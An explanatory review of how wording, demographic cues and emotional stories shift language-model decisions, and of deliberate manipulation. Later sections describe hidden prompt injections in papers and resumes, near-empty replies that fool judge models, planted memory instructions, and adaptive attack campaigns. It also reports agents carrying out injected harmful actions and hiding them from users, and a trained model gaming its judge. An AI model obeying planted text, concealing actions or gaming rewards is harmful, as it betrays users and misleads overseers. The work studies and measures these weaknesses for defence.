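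Run-to-run variation explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues repeated some of the scenarios three times with three of the models, in more conversational language. The models' recommendations still differed between the two framings much more often than between repeats of the same prompt. When the researchers restated the probability in one standard form, the rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, so the way the prompt expressed the probability must have caused most of the changes.

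The scenarios were invented, and a real user would read a paragraph of advice, not a one-word verdict. But people also noticed the difference in the explanations. Three raters who did not know which version they were reading scored 140 pairs of answers on how risky each answer made the action seem. The loss-framed answers averaged 3.51 out of 5, and the gain-framed answers 3.24.

### Framing and demographic groups

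Framing can also determine whether a model appears to discriminate. Models may respond differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", though the two claims express much the same stereotype. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight open models on positive and negative wordings of the same questions.

One of their tests, the BBQ benchmark, describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them behaved badly. The description leaves out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". On average, the models showed twice as much bias on negative questions as on positive ones. For disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored 28 towards the stereotype on negative questions and 13 against it on positive ones, where zero means no bias. An auditor who averaged the two scores would get about 7 and might conclude the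 model was nearly fair.

On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the pattern reversed, and all eight models gave more harmful replies to the positive wordings. Lim and colleagues suggest that models are less able to recognise a stereotype when the request sounds favourable. Neither wording is consistently riskier, so testing only one can miss harmful replies.

The third benchmark asked for yes-or-no decisions about individuals, and rewording the question could change which group a model favoured. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men when "yes" was the favourable answer, but favoured men when "no" was. Its scores imply that if men had a 50 per cent chance of a favourable decision, non-binary people would have a chance of about 55 per cent with the first wording and 44 per cent with the second. Llama 3.1 8B favoured non-binary people with both wordings.

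Prompts asking a model to be fair often lowered its average bias without closing the gap in bias between opposite wordings of a question. Lim and colleagues had the model restate each question in the opposite wording, write a guideline for itself and then revise its answer. This reduced the gap on the BBQ benchmark by 92 per cent on average, but took four calls to the model per question. The main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models generally, but not always, had smaller gaps.

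### Source attribution and agreement with the user

The stated author of a text can change how a model evaluates it. Kapetanovic and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale, agreement dropped from 95 to 15 per cent when the same text carried different attributions. According to *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), the study covered four models, which agreed closely when they did not know the source, and one of the labels was "a person from China". An author's identity is sometimes good evidence, since a pharmacist's statement about a dose deserves more trust than a stranger's. Models may learn such associations from their training text and apply them where they don't belong, as with nationality here.

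A user's opinions can sway a model too. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Developers can also use training rewards to counteract this tendency, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

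A user can influence the answer without stating an opinion. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) distinguish social pressure from questions that suggest an answer. In one of their cases, someone wants to know how to file a small claim against a chain whose local branch has closed, and the model has to decide whether this is a question about courts. Kim and colleagues ask this directly and also in the form "This is not a courts question, correct?" The right answer is yes to the first version and no to the second, so a model that always agrees gets only one of them right. A patient can have a similar effect in a medical consultation by naming a favoured diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) point out in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* that this narrows the context from which the model reasons.

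Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters on cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics. A model could have high average accuracy and still have almost no cases in which it answered every version correctly. This strict score can be low even for a fairly accurate model, because each yes-or-no case had more than 54 versions. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each version right would answer all of 60 versions correctly only about 5 per cent of the time. The strict score shows that the answers are not fully reliable, but it can't separate the effect of a suggestive question from ordinary errors.

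### Preference for inaction in moral choices

People often judge harm caused by an action more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. According to Chun and Elkins, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models avoid action in moral dilemmas even more than people do. Kapetanovic and colleagues write that, in the same study, framing shifted responses to moral decisions by 45 per cent for models and 5 per cent for humans. Safety training may contribute to the preference for inaction, since advising someone to do nothing often looks cautious.

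A bias toward inaction is easy to confuse with a bias toward the word "no". Suppose an employee asks a model whether to report a colleague's fraud, and the model answers "no". A tester can tell the two biases apart by also asking whether the employee should stay silent. A model biased toward inaction will answer "yes", while one biased toward the word "no" will answer "no" again and contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues' results could reflect either bias, because "no" always meant not taking the proposed action.

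The way options are presented can also distort such studies. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could shift when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about language models' moral judgements did not hold up. Models may still prefer inaction, but researchers have to vary the labels, order and wording before they can attribute an answer to a model's moral leanings.

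Most of these experiments send prompts to a model through a programming interface. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* instead used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet through their public websites with the default settings, which is closer to what users experience. But when a model declined to take a position, the researchers told it to choose an option, so an ordinary user might never have seen some of the recorded judgements.

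### Medical advice

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with clinicians on the same medical cases. Both answered three questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed further clinical resources. The researchers changed cues about gender, the style of the language or the format of the text, and chose gender cues that should not affect the clinical decision.

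Models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when gender or style changed but the clinical content did not. The format changes are harder to interpret because they could hide or play down clinical information. If a summary omits a symptom, different advice may be correct.

Changed advice also isn't always worse, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) measures accuracy as well as sensitivity. Physicians and five models answer the same three questions after references to gender are removed or the text is given a more colourful tone. Both studies use written cases, so they don't show what happens when a nurse can ask a follow-up question or a patient ignores the advice.

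### Hiring

Researchers who study hiring have long tested human employers by sending them matched applications that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts this method to language models. For each real job posting, it creates four pairs of fictitious candidates. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. With enough pairs, chance differences average out, and any remaining gap between the two groups must come from the name.

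Gender bias in models can run in an unexpected direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reports that earlier research often found that models scored women higher than men, even when the rest of the resume changed. But Sivakaminathan and Musi found that ChatGPT's evaluations reflected the gendered language of job advertisements, such as the emphasis on leadership and technical expertise in postings for male-dominated fields. A model that favours women with one advertisement may therefore not do so with another.

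A name can also affect a decision indirectly. Many employers might use one model to summarise resumes and then have a person or a second model decide from the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested this process by generating nearly one million summaries of 1,073 artificial resumes for 232 job titles, varying the race and gender suggested by the names. The evaluative language in the summaries varied more with the name than the facts did, and these differences made later hiring decisions less stable. An employer who checks only whether the facts are accurate would miss the differences in evaluative language.

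Photographs are another irrelevant cue. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o judged people's competence from their faces and showed a larger bias than human participants. The experiments included simulated employee selection. However, the prompt told the model to rely on its instincts when it was unsure, which may have made the bias larger than in an ordinary screening task.

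*Can AI Judge You?* notes that a model may change a resume's score without changing its shortlist recommendation. Whether the recommendation changes depends on how close the candidate is to the cut-off. The audit recommends that employers run small pilot studies with their own job profiles. That seems sensible, because a study that pairs invented candidates with real postings only simulates hiring and can't show where a particular employer's cut-off lies.

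### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Chun and Elkins found almost no bias when they gave models explicit rules and then tried to sway them with emotional stories. In one of their cases, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680, and an applicant for refinancing has a score of 672. The rules therefore require a refusal. The researchers prepared three versions of the application:

- The first adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. The score is still 672, so the model should refuse.
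- The second adds a neutral passage of about the same length, for instance about a botanical garden. The model should again refuse.
- The third raises the credit score to 700, so the model should approve.

Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of the emotional content, because both lengthen the prompt by about the same amount. The third version tests whether the model is using the facts, since a model that refused everyone would also pass the first two tests.

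The benchmark had nine such cases, three each on lending, emergency medicine and grade appeals. Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, judged each prompt 20 times. The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral passage (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4 points). Decisions differed in 2.9 per cent of matched pairs, and 45 per cent of these changes favoured the applicant, so they look like random variation.

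Chun and Elkins express the result as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂:

> h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of how framing affects people. With a baseline approval rate of 34 per cent, an h of 0.003 would change the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. An h of 0.3 would raise it to about 49 per cent, and an h of 0.8 to about 73 per cent.

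The closest human comparison is a review of 48 studies in which jurors heard evidence and were then told to disregard it. Their verdicts still shifted, with an h of about 0.30 to 0.45. No people judged the nine cases, so the claim that models are a hundred times less susceptible rests on a rough comparison between different tasks. Even so, the gap is large enough that models probably do better than people at this kind of task.

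Chun and Elkins also tested whether the models ignored the stories only because the prompt told them to. When they removed that instruction, the shift was still only 1.0 point. They then removed the rules that excluded personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. Approvals rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. This is compatible with no effect, but also with one larger than the 3 points they had set as the limit for a negligible change. Stories that another language model had written to be more persuasive produced a shift of 0.6 points, again with a wide interval.

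When the relevant evidence changed, the models responded correctly at least 97 per cent of the time in the lending and medical cases. They did so only about half the time in two of the grade appeals, which depended on whether a student had adequate documents. This makes it hard to interpret results from those two appeals in which an irrelevant detail did not change the decision.

The same models were far less robust to a direct command. When the researchers inserted an instruction to approve every case, the approval rate rose from 33.8 to 84.8 per cent. Seven of the eight models largely obeyed, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B approved everything. Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions barely changed. The researchers put the command before the description of the model's role, not in the applicant's statement, so the result doesn't show that an applicant could have achieved the same. Still, a model's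 resistance to emotional stories is no evidence that it will resist planted instructions.

### Clear rules and open judgement

Clear rules may protect a decision from irrelevant details because they push the probability of approval close to 0 or 1. Suppose that a sympathetic story adds 0.5 to the log-odds of approval, which are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for an approval probability p. An applicant with an even chance would rise to 62 per cent, while one with a 0.1 per cent chance would stay below 0.2 per cent. The log-odds shift equally in both cases, but a tester would notice the effect only in the first. If this explanation is right, a story makes little difference to an applicant with a score of 672 because the model is already almost certain to reject them.

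DeepSeek R1's written reasoning suggests a slightly different explanation, that a rule also gives the model a reason to disregard the emotional story. In Chun and Elkins's cases, R1 mentioned the story every time and explicitly rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. This reasoning may not fully reflect how the model reached its decision.

Both explanations predict more drift when the rules are vague. Chun and Elkins tested three ambiguous cases and found an average shift of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. In the case that depended on whether someone had made "substantial progress", the story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. In five immigration cases, the average shift was only 0.8 points but statistically significant, and it reached 6.1 points for Llama 3 8B. These results fit the prediction but are not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues'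 study is stronger evidence because 98 per cent of the changed recommendations involved the answer "uncertain".

Whether models are steadier than people also depends on the task. Models were steadier than jurors when they had rules to apply, but less steady than clinicians in triage and than ordinary people in moral dilemmas. The effect of gain-loss framing is harder to compare. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, people had to choose one of two policies for a disease that threatened 600 people. Describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths shifted their choices by about 50 percentage points, although later studies found smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues' models almost never reversed their advice, but unlike the people in that experiment, they could answer "uncertain".

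It is also debatable whether a model should ignore all these details. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, so someone has to decide which ones a model should keep. An earlier score may be informative if the first judge was competent, and a user who mentions the chance of failure may be signalling that failure would do them serious harm. A hardship story can include facts that bear on a loan, such as the loss of a job. Chun and Elkins deliberately left such facts out of their stories, but real applicants will include them.

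Another reason models do well with an explicit rule is that it settles in advance which details count. But a lender that only wants to compare a credit score with 680 doesn't need a language model, since one line of ordinary code can do it without error. Organisations are more likely to want a model for judgments they can't reduce to a rule, such as whether an explanation for a missed payment is convincing. Those are also the judgments that an irrelevant detail can most easily change.

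## How do people exploit these biases on purpose?

A seller who learns that a model favours products with an expert's endorsement can add one to the description. Sellers have always studied buyers this way, but human buyers differ from one another, and nobody can run the same experiment on one shopper a thousand times. Shoppers who use the same model, however, share one decision rule, so a seller can test that rule in private and apply the result to every purchase the model makes.

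Suppose a manipulation costs C to develop, raises the chance of a sale by Δ and earns a margin m on each extra sale. Over n decisions, it pays if:

> n × Δ × m > C

A gain of five percentage points on a $10 margin is worth an average of 50 cents per decision, so a seller who spends $5,000 on experiments needs 10,000 decisions to recover the cost. If ten models with different biases shared the market equally, the results of those experiments would apply to only a tenth of the decisions. But some manipulations cost almost nothing, so a single decision can cover the expense.

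### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025, news spread that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. The newspaper Nikkei counted 17 such papers, with lead authors from 14 institutions, according to Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. The instructions asked for a positive review or told the model to leave out weaknesses. Some were in white text on a white background, invisible to a person but readable by a program that extracts the text. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the journal Nature then found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions. According to The Decoder, a professor at the Korean university KAIST announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI.

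The organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejected that defence. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they called hidden prompts scientific misconduct even when reviewers are forbidden to use language models, and compared them to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected for containing a hidden prompt, though the conference's policies did not explicitly ban such prompts at the time.

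Experiments differ on how much such text raises a review score. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added a hidden request for praise to 1,441 papers, and the average rating rose by only about 0.35, to 7.21. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a much larger rise, from 5.34 to 7.99, but its author's own informal test found no effect when the user had asked the model for a critical review.

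Models often rate papers so highly that manipulation can raise the results only a little. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, raised acceptance to as much as 100 per cent with very simple hidden instructions, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95 per cent of the time anyway. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same problem with papers rejected by ICLR, another machine learning conference. Even the unaltered versions scored above the borderline for acceptance, perhaps because the authors had improved them before posting them online. One review system usually cut papers off before the conclusion, which contained the hidden text, so the researchers added the text directly to that system's input.

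More recently, ICML 2026 assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models, and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing prose. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of selection (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

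This trap exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among them. Models may obey a request for a higher score less often than this request for two harmless phrases, which doesn't conflict with anything the reviewer wants. Still, the result leaves little doubt that hidden text in a paper could steer leading models in 2026.

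Authors who try this have many potential targets. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed ICML participants after the conference, and 22.5 per cent of responding reviewers under the ban said they had used a model. But a manipulated review affects the outcome only if the people who make the final decision find it persuasive.

NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, also planted hidden prompts in 2026. Sören Auer, a reviewer, told The Transmitter that he had initially rejected a paper because he mistakenly thought its authors had inserted the text (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). He withdrew his objection after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them.

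### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants also hide text in their resumes, but it rarely contains instructions to the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1 per cent. Manual checks suggested that roughly 86 per cent of such flags were correct. More than 90 per cent of the flagged resumes contained only hidden keywords, such as extra skills. Applicants were already using this trick against older screening software in 2019. The published percentages imply that only about 140 resumes contained an instruction to a model. These figures count attempts and don't measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

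*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding one sentence to an invented resume could raise its rank. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked ten candidates for an IT support job, one of whom had the added sentence in their resume. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank them first, without mentioning a new qualification. When the candidates were equally qualified, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the resume up by an average of 4.2 places for the praise and 4.1 for the order, close to the maximum possible average gain of 4.5 places (from rank 5.5 to rank 1). GPT-4o mini moved it up by only 0.6 places for the praise and 2.4 for the order.

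In another pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. When a less experienced candidate's resume contained the order, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by 6.5 places on average. Even if the candidate had always started in last place, the new average rank would be 3.5, ahead of at least half of the more experienced candidates. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems too mild for this result. The word fits GPT-4o mini better, since praise didn't help weaker candidates at all with that model.

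### Model judges that accept empty answers

Developers often use a model to judge whether a reply matches the known right answer, and some use the verdict as a reward when they train another model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty replies, including single punctuation marks, and found that GPT-4o judged punctuation-only replies correct up to 35 per cent of the time.

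A model in training can find this weakness without anyone intending it, if a near-empty reply happens to earn a reward. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a model that ended up writing little except the opening words of an argument. The survey also covers deliberate attacks, such as JudgeDeceiver, which uses optimisation to find text that manipulates a judge's verdict.

The researchers who tested the ten replies also trained new judges that almost never accepted any of them, which is a good result against a fixed list. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) replaced the list with a search for short sequences that the judge itself would be likely to write at that point. These produced false positive rates above 90 per cent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with 54 to 72 per cent for the original list. All six judges were open models, and the search needs token probabilities,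 which a commercial judge may not reveal.

### Shopping agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, assigned labels at random, and varied prices, ratings and review counts. They then fitted a standard choice model in which a product's chance of selection is proportional to e^U, where U is the product's utility, the sum of the effects of these features.

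Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 per cent of the time at the bottom right, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10 per cent to 8 or 9 per cent.

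The choice model can convert these effects into prices. If a better position adds b to a product's utility, and utility falls by c × ln(price), the seller can multiply the price by e^(b/c) without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, b is 1.224 for the top row and c is 1.623, so a seller whose product moves to the top row can slightly more than double its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller can raise the price by only 17 per cent.

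The shop controls positions and labels, but sellers write their own descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product category and model, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. A seller who tests several versions and keeps the best could probably beat the average.

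*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much one extra sentence in a product's description adds to the price an agent will accept. The agent chose between two matched products, only one of which had the extra sentence. The researchers raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The table gives the price increase for headphones in per cent. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

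| Sentence in the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Only a few left | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.3 |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product described as having only a few left 95 per cent of the time, but a price increase of 1.6 per cent cancelled the effect. The weaker best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 product. A small premium can also mean that a model is very sensitive to price. For Claude Sonnet, the expert recommendation was worth only a small premium, even though it made the model favour the product at equal prices.

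Buecheler and colleagues treated all the claims as true, and popularity may be real evidence of quality. But the agent could not check the claims, so a seller who lied would have gained the same premium. Sellers can also gain by testing several sentences and using the best one. When the researchers selected the strongest of nine sentences and measured it again, its premium was 13.3 points higher than the average of the nine.

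A business can also gain an advantage by replying quickly to customers' AI agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft market simulation in which businesses sent proposals to such agents, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time under some conditions. Even in the best case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. *PriceBench* (2026) summarises the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

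Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and a bias may not persist after an update. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top when the official release replaced a preview version. A seller who had paid to study the preview would have had to repeat the research.

### Planted recommendations

Some companies try to influence an AI assistant before anyone asks it about a product. Many websites have a button that opens the visitor's assistant and asks it to summarize the page. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these buttons also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An instruction saved in the assistant's memory could affect later conversations. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but these counts don't show how often the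 prompts changed an assistant's recommendations.

Changing how a web page presents its content can make it more visible in the answers assistants generate when they search the web. Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that such changes increased a source's visibility by up to 40 per cent, according to *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026). Greater visibility does not necessarily lead to more sales, and some of these changes may simply make a page more useful.

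Agents also choose between software tools, usually based on descriptions that the tools' providers write. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which description quality affected which of five equivalent services a model selected.

### When competitors copy the trick

A manipulation becomes less valuable as competitors adopt it. In Baxi and colleagues' pool of equal candidates, the added sentence helped less with DeepSeek-V3.2 as more resumes contained it, and its success rate approached zero once about eight in ten did. Part of this decline is arithmetic. If k of the ten candidates add the sentence and take the top k places, their average gain is (10 − k) ÷ 2 places, which is 4.5 for one candidate and 1 for eight. When eight add it, the other two would each lose four places on average. A small gain for the manipulators can therefore accompany a large loss for everyone else,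 though Baxi and colleagues did not measure that loss.

Manipulating search assistants can leave all sellers worse off. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every product less often. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the assistants, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody did.

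Job applicants seem to be far from that point. Only about one in 1,400 of the resumes from hireEZ contained an instruction to a model, so an applicant who adds one will usually be the only one in the pool to do so. Baxi and colleagues found the largest gains in that situation.

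## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

The published attack success rate for a single model can be close to 0 or close to 100 per cent, depending on the test. Two reports from November 2026 give results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection hid 1,509 instructions in material that agents read while working for a user, and the model carried out none of them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the same model at Google DeepMind that succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios.

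Reflection used a static attack, a single message template written to look like it came from the user. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used adaptive attacks, which allowed up to 320 queries per scenario and could rewrite the planted text after each failure. Reflection tried to trigger harmful actions, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger, so a model could refuse because of the harm. The Google DeepMind attacks were meant to trigger a random action, usually harmless, that was unrelated to the user's task. To resist those, a model has to detect that the request didn't come from the user.

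Reflection found a similar gap when the user was the attacker. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier model, took a harmful next step in 0.6 per cent of fixed scenarios. The rate was 52.7 per cent when another model played a malicious user and adjusted its requests over up to 15 turns. Part of that increase may come from stricter scoring, since one step towards the harmful goal could count as a failure even if the model later refused.

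### What counts as an attempt and as a success

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025 with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to plant instructions that would make one of 13 models do something harmful. They could read the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 3.2 per cent of the attempts but 12.8 per cent of the submissions.

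In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives its published rate of 8.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant to an operator who cares mainly about the action. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, counted a human participant's attack as successful only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's task.

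Success rates for jailbreaks are more open to disagreement, because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count. Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used five models from different companies as judges. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time if one judge's vote was enough, 5.8 per cent if four had to agree and 1.4 per cent if all five did. Judges can also disagree about whether an attack on an agent succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, a model judge counted 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful and a rule-based check counted 15.4 per cent.

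Many companies also run separate filters alongside their models to detect attacks. Kurakin and colleagues turned these off for the Gemini models in their main experiments, so their success rates describe the models alone. In those experiments, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 97 of the researchers' own 100 scenarios. In a smaller experiment with Google's filters on, attacks on the same model succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios. But the smaller experiment also used different scenarios, a weaker attacker and 25 queries instead of 150, so the filters may explain only part of the gap.

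### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300.

Real attempts don't meet these conditions, partly because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. For example, an attempt might have a 10 per cent chance of success against 10 of 100 scenarios and no chance against the other 90. The average success rate is then 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken almost all of the 10 weak ones and none of the others, so about 10 per cent of scenarios are broken instead of 63 per cent.

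The competition data suggest that scenarios differ in this way. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of 37 scenarios, and 0.5 per cent succeeded. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, and independent of one another, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants chose their own scenarios, so some received fewer attempts, which probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

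At the other extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios, although only 8.5 per cent of the attempts against it succeeded. Because the success rate depends so much on whether it is measured per scenario or per attempt, the competition's apparently far lower rates are hard to compare with the rates near 100 per cent that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported for an earlier competition.

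Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their overall success rate. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared an attacking model that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before writing the next, using the same number of queries. The second method succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

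An attacker can succeed more often by reusing strategies that worked in earlier scenarios. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked the older Gemini 3.8 Flash without any record of earlier successes, it broke 65 of Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios within 150 queries. When it could save each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios, it broke 95.

Resending the same prompt is less effective than varying it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that ten varied attempts against Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small open model, would succeed at least once 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for one prompt sent ten times. The attempts were close to independent, but about half of all single attempts against this model succeeded, so the result may not carry over to models where single attempts rarely succeed.

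Success rates per attempt and per scenario also differed when Reflection paid Gray Swan to attack its Beam model with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but the system found a working attack in most scenarios. For requests about biological and chemical weapons, it succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the system for prompt injection against Claude models, so one trained against Beam might have done better.

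### Automated attackers in 2026

Kurakin and colleagues ran 16 attacking agents at once, in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 versions of the planted text, read the other agents' notes and see a ranking of the best attempts. An attack succeeded only if the target called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the attackers succeeded. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models.

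| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

The stronger attacker more than doubled the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash with the same number of queries. A deployed model may therefore become easier to attack as attackers improve, even if the model itself does not change.

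Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the weaker model, but when it attacked itself, it failed more often per query as the search went on. At a constant chance of failure per query, 13 failures after 150 queries would imply about 26 after 320, but there were 34. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be chance, though it would also be expected if the attackers were learning.

Within the Gemini family, defence has improved more than attack since 3.6 Flash, at least for a fixed number of queries. When each model attacked itself with 150 queries, the attacks succeeded in 83 scenarios for 3.6 Flash, 18 for 3.7 Flash, 27 for 3.8 Flash and 13 for Argon. Google was testing its own models, so comparisons with the open-weight models need caution. But the attackers started with a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, so the design doesn't obviously favour Google.

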